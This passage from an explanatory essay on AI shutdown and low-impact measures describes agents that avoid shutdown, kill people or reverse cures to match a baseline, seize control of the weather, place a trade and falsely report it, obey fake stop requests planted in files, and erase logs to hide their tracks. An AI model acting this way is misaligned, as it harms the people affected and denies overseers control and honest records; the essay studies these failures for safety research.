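It also had to look far enough ahead. Suppose the only other task in the measure is to stay on, worth 1 point per step, with the paper's discount of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250 points. Waiting one step and then disabling it is worth 249. An agent that compares only these two options finds a difference of 1 and disables the switch. If it compared disabling the switch now with actually being shut down, it would find a difference of 250.

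The two groups got different results with the starting-state baseline. In the DeepMind experiments, every agent with that baseline left the switch alone, which the researchers attributed to the fact that disabling it is irreversible. Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent disabled the switch unless they set the penalty weight above 1. The DeepMind group tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best, so the choice of weight may explain the difference.

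The result also depends on how the experiment represents shutdown. The DeepMind group notes that the pattern for the fixed baseline didn't hold in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. An experiment in which shutdown ends the episode is therefore a poor guide to how an agent would behave if it had to keep acting while it shuts down.

### Comparing with the current state

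A commenter on Krakovna's post suggested comparing each outcome with the world as it is now, instead of with the fixed baseline that causes so much trouble. Turner replied that he liked the idea a lot and often came back to it, but he thought it leads to "pretty heavy shutdown avoidance incentives".

His reason is that the agent is on now and could avoid shutdown, so letting somebody switch it off would be a large change. In the example with a discount of 0.996, being on is worth 250 points and being off is worth nothing. Staying on is therefore a deviation of 250 if the baseline has the agent already off, and shutting down is an equally large deviation if the baseline is the current state. Counting only losses doesn't help in the second case, because shutdown is a loss of ability.

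A designer can try to outweigh this incentive by ranking obedience above it. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five separate scores, for deference to humans, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task, in that order of priority. The low-impact score compares the agent's expectations after an action with its expectations if the world stayed as it is, the kind of comparison that worried Turner. But Nayebi sets the weights so that no gain in the low-impact or task score can make up for a failure to defer. He proves that the best policy in a one-round game is always to wait for a human's decision, and he extends the result to longer games, where he bounds the probability of failure.

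The proof requires the weights to be far enough apart. For longer games, it also requires the agent to have learned each score accurately. Nayebi's agent does not undo finished work because it takes no further actions once it is off. In the town, it would leave the pipe mended on Wednesday and would also leave the pumps dosing.

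## Whether beneficial effects must be undone

Taken literally, an outcome-based definition of shutdown can require an agent to undo the good it has done. This happens when the baseline is fixed, the tolerance is tight and the deviation measure counts every difference from the baseline, whether good or bad. Suppose doctors score patients' health out of 10. Without the agent, Ana would have stayed at 3 and Ben at 8. The agent cured Ana, who now scores 8, and injured Ben, who now scores 3. Each is 5 points from the baseline, so making Ana ill again would reduce the deviation as much as healing Ben.

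Making someone ill is usually easier than making them well, so an agent with a short grace period might start with Ana. A looser tolerance doesn't help much. If the measure adds up the two deviations and ε is 5, the agent only has to correct one patient's deviation, and the formula gives Ben no priority.

### Two ways back to a thousand deaths

How an agent would undo a benefit depends on what the measure compares. In the version of the cancer example on Arbital's *low impact* page, the AI treats the world's death rate as a single quantity, so after the cure it acts to keep the annual death statistics unchanged.

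In a region where 1,000 people would have died this year without the agent, the cure saves 100 of them, so 900 die. One measure could compare the number of deaths in the worlds with and without the agent. Another could count the people who are alive in one world and dead in the other.

| What the agent does next | Deaths | Deviation in the death count | Deviation person by person |
|---|---|---|---|
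| Leaves the cure alone | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| Lets the 100 patients die after all (reversal) | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Kills 100 other people (compensation) | 1,000 | 0 | 200 |

If the measure compares only the death count, killing 100 strangers satisfies the definition. If it compares outcomes person by person, killing them doubles the deviation, because the patients are still alive and the strangers are now dead. Reversal, in which the patients themselves die, satisfies both measures. An agent judged on the death count could also mix the two methods, and would presumably choose whichever deaths were easiest to bring about.

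A designer might try to prevent this with a more detailed measure, such as one that counts deaths separately for each district and age group. The strangers whose deaths offset the patients' survival would then have to come from the same districts and age groups as the patients. Each added detail leaves fewer people whose deaths would restore the expected counts, until only the patients are left. More detail therefore protects the strangers by endangering the patients. It can't protect both groups while the measure still treats 900 deaths as a departure from 1,000.

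Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar swap involving options instead of lives. They consider empowerment, which is roughly how reliably an agent can reach many different states. If an agent takes the sushi off the conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place, its empowerment could stay the same. A penalty for reduced empowerment would then not count the broken vase.

Some people think a good act can make up for a bad one. Foerster's *Moral Offsetting* discusses Jeff, who eats meat and gives an extra $200 a year to animal charities because he has worked out that the gift prevents as much harm as his diet causes. Jeff helps different animals from the ones he harms, just as the AI's patients are different people from its victims.

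Moral theories disagree about Jeff. If morality requires the best available set of actions, he acts wrongly, since he could donate and skip the meat. In Kantian ethics, good deeds don't excuse intentional harm either. But one form of consequentialism compares an act only with what would have happened without it, so Jeff may eat the meat if he wouldn't have donated otherwise. The same reasoning could excuse an AI that would cure people only if it could restore the death rate afterwards. Foerster notes that some philosophers see such verdicts as a reason to reject the theory.

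The AI doesn't meet Foerster's definition of moral offsetting, which requires the person to do the good act in order to make up for the bad one. The AI instead does something bad to make up for a cure, and it is hard to see why a cure would need making up for.

Foerster also excludes cases where no harm remains, such as a parent who drops a child off at soccer practice and picks her up later. Some reversals also leave no harm, but reopening the leak the water agent fixed would take water away from people who now have it.

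### Counting only losses

An obvious reply is to give the distance a sign, so that only changes for the worse count. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, do this for individual people. If U is how well off a person is, then

harm = max(0, U in the baseline − U now)

benefit = max(0, U now − U in the baseline).

Two actions can produce the same overall change, measured as benefit minus harm, even when only one of them hurts anybody. Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Out of 1,000 patients, 200 die under either treatment. But the first saves 300 people and harms nobody, while the second saves 400 and kills 100 who would have recovered without it. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract an additional penalty for harm,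 which makes the first treatment score higher.

In the cancer example, this measure lets the agent stop and leave the cure in place, since nobody is worse off than in the baseline. Killing 100 strangers would count as 100 harms, but letting the 100 patients die would count as none, because they would have died without the agent. A measure that counts only losses removes the agent's reason to reverse a benefit but gives it no reason to preserve one. The agent might shut down the machines that make the drug to save a little electricity.

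Richens and colleagues let the designer choose the baseline, which could be how the patients would fare if the agent left them alone from now on. Withdrawing the cure would then count as 100 harms. But under this from-now baseline, the water agent would never have to cancel its dosing programme.

Another difficulty is that nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, penalise an action according to the share of people it leaves worse off than a reference action would. In their example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total score, 30, but half of the outcomes are worse than medication would have given. Using medication the second time lowers the total to 29 and the share of worse outcomes to a quarter. Li and colleagues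 can't estimate from real patients' data how strongly each person's two possible outcomes are correlated, so they have to assume a value, and they recommend trying a range.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that comparisons of this kind can go round in a circle. They imagine three ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis, and rank the outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects):

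| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | One-sixth of patients get 1, five-sixths get 4 |
| Strong antibiotics | Half get 2, half get 5 |
| Weak antibiotics | Five-sixths get 3, one-sixth get 6 |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A doctor who switched treatments whenever the switch helped at least as many patients as it harmed could move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though at least two-thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than on nothing.

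Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare averages, which can't rank treatments in a circle. (All three treatments average 3.5.) But averages again let benefits offset harms. If every life counts the same, 100 cures and 100 killings leave the average where it would have been without the agent. The average is therefore a poor test of whether the agent has left any harm behind, though an agent that maximised the average would still do better to cure people and kill nobody.

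### Gains and losses for different people

Measures based on options can also count only losses, as truncated relative reachability does. Without discounting, that version gave the agent in the vase experiment no reason to put the vase back. However, it measures only what the agent itself can still do. *Be Considerate* (2021) criticises this approach and argues that an agent should consider the wellbeing and future abilities of everyone its actions affect, since an effect that is good for one party may be bad for another.

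Suppose the leak in the town had been feeding a pond from which a market gardener pumps water. The water agent's repair improves the supply to 300 homes but dries out the pond. If the measure covers only the agent's own options, the repair may add nothing to it, because the agent could refill the pond at any time. If the measure covers everybody's options but counts only losses, it includes the gardener's loss but not the gain to the 300 homes. The agent then has a reason to reopen the leak after the stop order to restore one gardener's water.

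It could also run a hose to the garden. That would be compensation too, but nobody would object to it, so banning all compensation would be a mistake.

The cancer cure would also cause losses. The *low impact* page mentions that hospitals would earn less. If a loss-only measure included hospital income, the AI would have a reason to restore that income, perhaps by finding new patients for the hospitals.

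The designer has to decide whether one person's gain can cancel another person's loss. If so, the AI can offset killing some people by curing others. Otherwise, the AI will nearly always have something to undo, because most useful work leaves somebody slightly worse off.

Loss-only penalties are still in use, and they reduce harm. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing and penalises only negative effects. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do favours for one team that harm an absent team. In cases designed as traps, a penalty for harming the absent team cut the share of harmful favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. The penalty also made the agents less helpful, lowering the rate at which they granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%.

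These agents chose whether to do a favour. The experiment doesn't show whether the same penalty would lead them to withdraw favours they had already done.

### Exempting the consequences of the task

Perhaps the agent should leave alone whatever follows from the task it was given. The *low impact* page tests this idea on an AI that has to paint all cars pink. People will notice the new colour, and whoever ordered the paint job presumably wants them to. An AI that minimised every difference might interfere with people's eyesight to stop them noticing. Exempting the consequences of the finished task would prevent this.

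The exemption is also too broad. If the paint is made of replicating nanomachines, like those in Yudkowsky's shutdown example, they may keep multiplying after the cars are pink. Their multiplication is a further consequence of the painting, just as the owners' surprise is, so the AI would have no reason to stop it.

Arbital suggests that the two might be separated by what usually happens. Nearly every way of painting a car pink leads people to notice, while very few lead to runaway nanomachines. But Arbital also points out that if an AI has to shut down a nuclear power plant, its operators want it to prevent any release of radioactivity, even if a typical shutdown releases some.

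Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. The designer marks the goal, such as "the car is pink", and the agent must not interfere with the goal's direct effects, called its children in the graph. The agent may offset anything else.

This works quite well for the paint example. The owner notices because the car is pink, so the agent has to leave that effect alone. The nanomachines multiply for a separate reason, the kind of paint the agent chose, so the agent may clean them up.

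The power plant is a harder case, because shutting it down might stop a cooling pump, and the loss of cooling would release radioactivity. That release follows from the goal itself, so if the rule protects everything further down the graph, the agent has to let it happen. If the rule protects only the direct effects, the agent may prevent the release, but it may also spoil the owner's enjoyment of the pink car, which comes one step after noticing the colour.

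Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a causal graph and a distinct goal state, so it doesn't yet cover ongoing tasks such as keeping the town's water pressure steady.

### Bringing human values back in

People want the AI to leave the owner's surprise alone but stop the nanomachines because they like one result and dislike the other. Yudkowsky objects that an AI can't sort consequences this way without knowing a good deal about human values. Researchers had turned to low impact hoping to avoid that requirement. They expected "change as little as possible" to be a simpler instruction than "do nothing bad", but it loses that simplicity if the AI must recognise bad changes in order to follow it.

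Lindner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using the example of a chemical plant. An AI is rewarded for production and penalised for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction gives off 10 tonnes of oxygen and another gives off 8 tonnes of poison for the same output, the AI chooses the poison. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help, since a large penalty makes the AI close the plant and a smaller one still makes it choose the lighter waste. The same AI would have no reason to capture carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

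A designer can build values into the measure. Relative reachability and attainable utility are both examples of a more general formula:

d = Σₓ wₓ f(Vₓ(bₜ) − Vₓ(sₜ)).

Each x is something that might matter, such as clean air or drinking water. Vₓ is how good a state is in that respect, wₓ is its weight, and f determines whether gains count as well as losses. With suitable choices, oxygen incurs no penalty and poison incurs a large one. But Lindner and colleagues point out that the designer then has to write value functions that work in every possible state. The designer can get these wrong as easily as the original reward, and the impact penalty was supposed to guard against mistakes in the reward.

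More recent work hasn't removed this difficulty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises attainable utility so that designers can use any scoring function, and its method adjusts the penalty's strength during operation to guarantee a limit on how often violations occur. Designers still have to choose a scoring function that treats a cure differently from an injury.

Naiff and Goel are more hopeful, arguing that learning what people consider a large impact should be easier than learning everything people value. Gandhi and Hitler, for example, would have agreed that invading Poland was a big change, though not on whether it was a good one. When people disagree about the size of an impact, Naiff and Goel suggest using the highest estimate, because overestimating only makes the agent more cautious than necessary.

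This argument works for an agent that hasn't acted yet, but not for one that has to clean up, because by then the agent needs to know whether the change was good, and Gandhi and Hitler disagreed about that. Overestimating the size of a change is also no longer the cautious choice. If one resident thinks the mended pipe is a huge change, using the highest estimate gives the agent a stronger reason to reopen the leak.

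The need for values is a smaller problem if people only have to judge a few effects. The town can tell the agent to leave the pipe alone without writing down everything it cares about. The *low impact* page suggests a similar fallback, in which operators approve a limited number of good consequences and the measure alerts them to any other large ones. It also warns that the AI might try to influence which consequences they approve.

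### When people have come to rely on a change

People may have good reason to keep a change even if they agree it was a mistake. Naiff and Goel argue that reversing changes made long ago can do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions based on those changes.

Suppose the order to stop the water agent comes three weeks after the repair. Before the repair, 40 homes on a hill had so little pressure during the day that each kept a storage tank and filled it at night. The residents never knew that a leak was the cause. After the repair restored daytime pressure, they got rid of the tanks.

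| | World without the agent | Repair left alone | Leak reopened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | Leaking | Sound | Leaking |
| Hill homes with a tank | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Hill homes without water by day | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Reopening the leak returns the pipe to its old state but doesn't reverse the other changes in the town. The homes on the hill end up worse off than they are now and than they would have been if the agent had never existed.

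Whether the agent has a reason to reopen the leak depends on which features the measure covers. If it covers only the pipe, reopening the leak produces a perfect match. If it also covers the water supply to each home, reopening the leak removes one difference and adds 40, so even a measure that can't distinguish good changes from bad ones may favour leaving the repair alone. A measure that counts only losses would also count the 40 dry homes, provided it covered losses to the residents and not just to the agent.

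The agent could instead reopen the leak and put the tanks back. This would match the baseline in every row of the table, but it would overrule 40 households about what they keep in their own homes. Arbital describes an extreme version, in which an AI edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had never acted.

Naiff and Goel think that some offsetting over short periods is desirable, but that offsetting becomes more dangerous as time passes. However, time is only a rough guide to how much people rely on a change. A surgeon may begin an operation within an hour of the water coming back on, while people may never depend on a pipe to an empty house.

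The benefit of reopening the leak would also be short-lived, even by the agent's own measure. In the baseline, the town's engineers find the leak 30 days after the agent did, so the agent would cut off 40 homes to match the baseline for nine days.

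## Unfinished effects and cleanup that requires further action

Sometimes people want an agent to clean up after itself. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that must open the front door to leave a house and go to a shop. Unless it closes the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase in the house.

Closing the door is a form of offsetting, since it undoes something the agent did. If a designer removes every reason to offset in order to protect the vase on the conveyor belt, the agent may have no reason to close the door, and the vase in the house may be broken.

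### The open door

The stepwise baseline has this fault. Designers usually combine it with a forecast of each action's later effects. When the agent opens the door, the forecast includes a broken vase, so the agent receives a penalty. Once the agent is outside, the comparison starts again from the current state. If the agent does nothing now, the door stays open and the vase breaks, so the baseline already includes a broken vase. Walking to the shop also leads to a broken vase, so it adds no penalty.

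Suppose the penalty for the vase is 1 and the effort of closing the door lowers the agent's score by 0.1. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent scores −1 if it leaves the door open and −1.1 if it closes it. If the measure counts every difference, closing the door scores even lower, because saving the vase now departs from the default. A fixed baseline compares the house with one where nobody opened the door, and the penalty of 1 recurs at every step while the vase is broken. Over ten steps, the agent loses 10 points if it leaves the door open and 0.1 if it closes it.

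A stop order could arrive while the agent stands outside the open door. If the agent halts there, the vase breaks, even though halting satisfies the process-based definition and exactly matches the from-now baseline.

### Means and purpose

Krakovna and colleagues think offsetting is desirable when the effect isn't part of the task's objective. Lindner and colleagues generalize this by proposing that an agent should undo states that were only a means to the task and keep the consequences of completing it. By this test, the agent should close the door, which it opened only to get to the shop, but leave the vase beside the conveyor belt unbroken, because saving it was the task.

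The test works well for the town's leak. Suppose the water agent closed two valves to isolate the pipe during the repair, and they are still closed when the stop order arrives. The agent should reopen the valves and leave the pipe mended.

The dosing programme is harder because it is unfinished. The chemical is a means, so the test seems to tell the agent to cancel the remaining doses. But suppose the early doses loosen old deposits inside the pipes and the later ones bind what is left to the pipe walls. Stopping on Wednesday would then leave the town with loose deposits and nothing to bind them:

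| | Days of dosing still to come | Homes with brown water next week |
|---|---|---|
| World without the agent | 0 | 0 |
| Cancel on Wednesday | 0 | 400 |
| Finish the programme | 6 | 20 |

Halting the programme midway is worse than either finishing it or never starting it. With a fixed baseline, the agent cancels the programme if the measure covers only the chemical, but finishes it if the measure covers only the colour of the tap water.

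A fixed baseline can also include a disaster, as the from-now baseline did for the self-driving car. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an AI takes over a moving car from a human driver, so the car crashes in the baseline where the AI never touches the controls. A designer could replace "do nothing" with a policy that experts know to be safe, but doing so takes time and isn't always feasible.

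The agent could also stop aiming for a single counterfactual world. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) divides cleanup into two choices, which safe state to aim for and how to reach it. The town might accept either a finished programme or a gradual end to the dosing, and the agent would pick whichever it could reach more easily. The method assumes that somebody has already labelled each state as safe or harmful, so it needs the value judgements that impact measures were meant to avoid. A water engineer could probably make those judgements for one dosing programme in an afternoon.

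### Planning the ending in advance

Yudkowsky's abort plans move this work to before the task begins. In the car-painting example, where switching the AI off may leave its nanomachines working, an AI with an abort button would proceed as follows:

1. Before building anything, it plans how to end the job from every stage the job will pass through.
2. It designs the nanomachines so that they can destroy themselves on command, and so that their copies can too.
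3. When someone gives the abort instruction, the AI takes as little further action as possible, perhaps sending a single signal.
4. All the nanomachines, including the copies, quietly self-destruct.

To put the requirement exactly, write a(t) for the state that results if the agent works until time t and then aborts. The plan is abortable if

d(a(t), b) ≤ ε

for every t before the job is finished, where b is the baseline at the time of comparison. An ordinary low-impact plan only has to turn out well if the agent completes it. An abortable one also has to turn out well if someone interrupts it on a Wednesday.

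For the dosing programme, the agent could load seven endings with the timetable, one for each day. If the stop order came on Wednesday, the controllers would switch to that day's ending, perhaps a few days of smaller doses, and the agent could turn itself off at once. If Wednesday had no safe ending, the agent would have to choose another treatment, even a slower one.

The water agent might fit a clamp on Monday so that the leak reopens on Wednesday. An abort plan also arranges the undoing in advance, but it ends an unfinished job when someone asks, whereas the clamp undoes a finished job whether or not anyone wants that.

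Nobody can be sure an abort plan works until someone uses it. If one nanomachine made a faulty copy that ignored the abort signal, that copy could keep replicating after the AI had switched off.

Some current software agents use a simpler version of this. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that writes a compensating action for each step when it builds a workflow, and runs those actions in reverse order if something fails. An agent that had booked a flight and then a hotel would cancel the hotel and then the flight. STRATUS keeps a stack of the actions it has taken, and an "Undo Agent" reverts them. *POLAR* objects that people can check such a rollback only after it has run, whereas Yudkowsky's proposal has the AI decide on the ending before it starts.

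### A shutdown button and an abort button

Arbital also describes an abort utility function, which requires more than a shutdown utility function does. Under it, the AI safely ends all its previous plans and actions with little impact, then suspends itself to disk with its log files intact.

On Wednesday, the shutdown function would leave the pumps dosing, while the abort function would bring the programme to a safe end before shutting down. Arbital calls the abort function better but more difficult, and recommends working on the shutdown function first.

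That order makes sense, because the abort function raises the same problem as the mended pipe. Taken literally, "all previous plans and actions" includes Monday's repair. The designer has to restrict the phrase to unfinished work, and then define "unfinished" for an ongoing task such as keeping the water pressure steady.

Arbital also requires the shutdown function to be "omni-safe", meaning that the AI would still just shut down even if it could directly bring about any outcome. A function that rewards closeness to a baseline does not easily meet this requirement, because the AI would instead pick the world that matches the baseline in every detail, including the leaking pipe and, if the measure covered them, the residents' memories.

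### Cleaning up means staying on

While the water agent is tapering off the doses, it is still running and sending commands, so it hasn't stopped by the process-based definition. If it halts at once, it meets that definition but may fail the outcome-based one. The grace period g in the outcome condition allows time for cleanup, but during that time the town's system is still active after an order to stop.

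This makes supervision harder, because an engineer who sees the agent adjusting a pump two hours after the order can't easily tell whether it is cleaning up or ignoring the order. Conitzer has a related concern about an AI that postpones its own shutdown, since people may not like what it does in the meantime. For example, a language model with a standing instruction to complete all its objectives might finish its other work first, even if its main instruction was to shut down quickly.

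Agents can also choose the wrong cleanup. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) examined 30 episodes from public reports about three coding agents. In one, a user typed "STOP" when Google's Gemini CLI began making edits nobody had asked for. The agent stopped editing, but it also treated the order to stop as an order to undo, and ran a command to revert the files without checking whether they contained unsaved work.

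In Yan's sample, people's interventions fully contained the problem in 6 episodes, partly contained it in 8 and failed in 8. In the other 8, nobody tried to intervene or the outcome is unknown. Yan chose episodes with detailed reports, so these figures don't show how often such failures happen. The episodes include several pending effects that a stop command might miss. For example, one user capped an hourly schedule at 17 runs and later counted 116.

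Even the report that a process has stopped can be wrong. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that runs a model's tools, describes three trials in which the tester interrupted a 30-second command partway through. Each time, the software immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its side effect.

An abort plan reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. The agent can halt after sending one signal, but the pump controllers then do the cleanup. If they count as subagents, the system is still running. A designer could make an exception for simple devices that follow a fixed, approved procedure and can't start anything new. The engineer would then have a short list of things that may still be active, each with a known end.

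### How restoring the world turns into controlling it

Unlike closing a door, matching a baseline exactly is a task with no end, because the agent's past actions keep having consequences and the outcome condition covers every later moment.

An old objection to impact penalties is that an agent required to keep the weather as it would otherwise have been would have a reason to take control of it. Weather is chaotic, so any small disturbance will eventually put storms in different places. Comparing only coarse features, such as the number of storms in a region, doesn't avoid the problem, because a small disturbance eventually changes those too.

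A good reply is to compare the agent's forecasts for the two worlds instead of the worlds themselves. For example, if a storm forms whenever an odd number of a million tossed coins land heads, turning over one coin changes whether it forms. But an agent that can't see the other coins would put the chance of a storm at 50% both before and after, so it would find no deviation and have nothing to correct.

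This works only for effects the agent can't foresee, and a capable agent will foresee some long chains of events. Suppose the water agent predicts that its repair will keep a café's cellar dry, so the café will stay open and a rival across the street will close in the spring. If the measure covers which businesses are open, the agent has a reason to interfere with the café trade. Lindner and colleagues note that the problem grows as agents get better at predicting detailed consequences. Making agents worse at prediction would be a poor solution, since they need the same ability to avoid harm.

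Arbital's *low impact* page calls several behaviours of this kind "stasis incentives". An AI might spread across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to how it would have been. It might paint the cars with nanomachines that also set up a weather-control system, so that its later actions would no longer disturb the weather. A badly chosen impact measure might even be lowest when all matter is frozen in place.

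The page also describes the opposite failure. If the AI will rearrange the atmosphere whatever it does, and the penalty is already at its maximum, it can move the air wherever suits its plans without any further penalty.

Shutdown creates the same incentive even if the agent has nothing to repair. Arbital gives the example of a matter-consuming subagent that keeps the AI off. Suppose switching off gives a 99.9% chance of staying off. A guard program might raise that to 99.99%, and a larger one to 99.999%. Each improvement is smaller than the last, but an agent scored only on this probability has no reason to decline any of them.

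A generous tolerance ε doesn't help by itself, because the agent can still try to become more certain that it will stay within the tolerance. It needs either a level of confidence that counts as enough or a penalty on actions taken to gain more. The penalty also has to be designed carefully. The *low impact* page describes a proposed penalty that was a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes. An agent with that penalty would have devoted itself to preventing extremely unlikely events.

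Conitzer has the same worry about an AI whose main goal is to be shut down. Before switching off, such an AI might make major changes to the world to ensure that its shutdown plan couldn't fail or to prepare backup plans. If the shutdown button didn't turn it off, it might press the button over and over, or gather resources to make sure it had really pressed it.

Conitzer's remedy is to make the harmless way of stopping the easiest. The AI sits inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that restrict what it can do. The inner one is weak enough that any worrying ability would let the AI break out. A simple, reliable off button sits just outside the inner sandbox but inside the much stronger outer one. An AI that aims to be off can press it immediately, without changing the outside world. Conitzer also suggests an impact penalty to discourage the AI from doing anything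 else on the way to the button.

The design suits an AI that hasn't yet affected much outside its sandbox. The water agent has already loaded a timetable into the pumps, and if it shut down by the quickest route, the pumps would keep following it.

### What current agents can undo

Many agents in use today struggle to undo ordinary mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories and other records over long periods, calls rollback the rarest capability. Undoing effects outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion, is even rarer.

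The most direct measurements come from Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*. They collected 129 errors that agents had made during simulated tasks, such as changing a setting on the wrong phone line. They restored each environment to the moment just after the error and let other models continue from there. Before testing any model, they checked whether each error could be fixed:

- For 57 errors, they carried out a fix that worked.
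- For 15, they proved from the environment's code that no available action could fix the error.
- For the other 57, they couldn't establish either.

GPT-6.1-sol did best of the 12 models. It corrected 21% of the errors it faced without help and 43% with a repair plan. It recovered completely in 16% of runs without help and 27% with a plan. Complete recovery also required finishing the task and, where there was a user, disclosing the error. Across all the models, the error was corrected in only 2% of runs without help.

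Telling a model that it had inherited an error, or even where the error was, made little difference. A plan did help. On errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 43% of them without a plan and 81% with one. This is some support for preparing an abort plan in advance, since even a capable model often fails to work out the repair for itself. (The researchers ran GPT-6.1-sol at low reasoning effort, so it might do better with more time to think.)

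In nine of the 30 cases that Dokme and colleagues traced step by step, a fix was possible just before the mistaken action but impossible just after it. In one of these, a user asked an agent to add a company to a watchlist. The agent had no tool for that, so it placed an order for one share and told the user that the company was on the list. The trading system could mark the order as cancelled but couldn't delete it.

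A cancelled order would be good enough for most users, but it would still deviate from a fixed baseline that covered the order book. The agent would then have a reason to look for another way to access the trading system's records.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that an agent can exactly reverse from those it can only compensate for. For example, an agent can send a correction after an email, or cancel a booked ticket and pay a fee. Neither step restores the world to its earlier state, but the result may be acceptable.

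*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must already have the authority to restore that state, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. A message sent to an outsider fails the last condition even if the agent later deletes it.

One paper applied a five-level reversibility scale to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to software. The safest class, which includes tools that only read information, contained 333 tools. Of the other 203, 115 were in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts, and when one author reviewed a sample with AI help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class.

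Waghmare and Sufi also tested cleanup of files that someone else had edited after the agent changed them. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. Merging the two sets of changes worked when they were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created returned the database to how it looked before the agent acted, but also deleted a row that someone had added later. A check against the fixed baseline might have counted that result as a perfect cleanup.

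An agent may not know what there is to undo. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks in which an action succeeded but the confirmation was lost. The agents completed 83.5% of tasks in normal conditions. When the confirmation was lost, they completed 46.7% of the tasks they could otherwise do. Agents that tried again without checking duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

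The main experiment used two small models and tested recovery from a fault more than undoing earlier actions. But an agent cleaning up could make the same mistake by issuing a refund twice. Some services could recognise and ignore a repeated request, and the duplicates disappeared on the payment tasks where they did.

Restoring the agent itself is easier than reversing its effects. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) found that a saved copy brought back an agent's earlier behaviour, while asking a model to write an undo for the change did not. Neither could take back answers the agent had already given to users. *AgentRewind* (2026) can return an agent and its working environment to an earlier checkpoint, which is useful as long as the agent's effects stay inside that environment. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) uses similar restoration in games and simulated households, and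 warns against treating it as a way to reverse real-world consequences.

Once effects have left the agent's environment, someone else often has the ability to undo them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that banks can void fraudulent transactions and social media companies can take down posts. It proposes similar procedures for agents' actions, but warns that users might then supervise their agents less carefully. Nothing can undo a physical injury, so the options are to prevent it or compensate the victim.

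### What shutdown tests record

The tests in *ShutdownMod* don't measure what a model leaves behind. The researchers took 50 tasks or recorded sessions from each of three collections of software work, and inserted each stop request at ten points in the recording. The share of responses that didn't comply was low overall, but it varied between models:

| Source of tasks | All seven models | Highest for one model |
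|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 0.8% | 3.6% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 3.6% | 11.7% (Qwen 3.8 27B) |
| SWE-chat (real developers' sessions) | 1.4% | 6.1% (Qwen 3.8 27B) |

In the smaller set of runs where the models couldn't verify the request, Qwen's rate on the command-line tasks rose to 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23%. The researchers also hid fake stop requests in files that the models read during a task. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none. An agent that stops too readily could abandon a dosing programme halfway because of a fake stop request in a spreadsheet.

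A model passes the test by replying that it will terminate. The researchers block any task commands it proposes after the request, so it can't cause effects that need cleanup or do any cleanup itself. They also note that such a reply doesn't establish a lasting shutdown.

The scoring could count good cleanup as a failure. If a model responds to the stop request by proposing another task command, the test records non-compliance. A water agent that sent one command to end the dosing safely before switching off would presumably get the same score as one that kept working.

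A test of leftover effects would have to keep the environment running after the model stopped. *SecondChance* already restores environments partway through a task and checks their final state. Researchers could adapt it by sending a stop order right after restoring the environment, allowing an approved set of cleanup commands, and checking the environment again once any scheduled jobs had run.

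## The incentive to erase evidence that the system existed

To check what a stopped agent has left behind, people need records of what it did. In the town, the engineers would read the water agent's logs and talk to the operators who worked with it. The logs and the operators' memories wouldn't exist if the agent had never run. Under a fixed baseline, they therefore count as things it left behind, so it may have a reason to get rid of them.

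The argument has four steps:

1. The outcome condition compares the actual world with a world in which the agent never ran.
2. That world contains no logs of the agent's work, no memories of it and no reports about it.
3. If the deviation measure covers such things, every trace adds to the deviation.
4. An agent that removes a trace without disturbing anything else therefore brings the world closer to the baseline. After a stop order, it has no task reward to lose by doing so.

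Lindner and colleagues use the phrase "covers up its tracks" for offsetting in general. They have cases like the vase in mind, but the phrase is literally true when an agent erases logs and memories. An agent can also cover its tracks without undoing anything useful. For example, the water agent could leave the pipe mended and delete only the record of who mended it.

### Why anyone would want an undetectable AI

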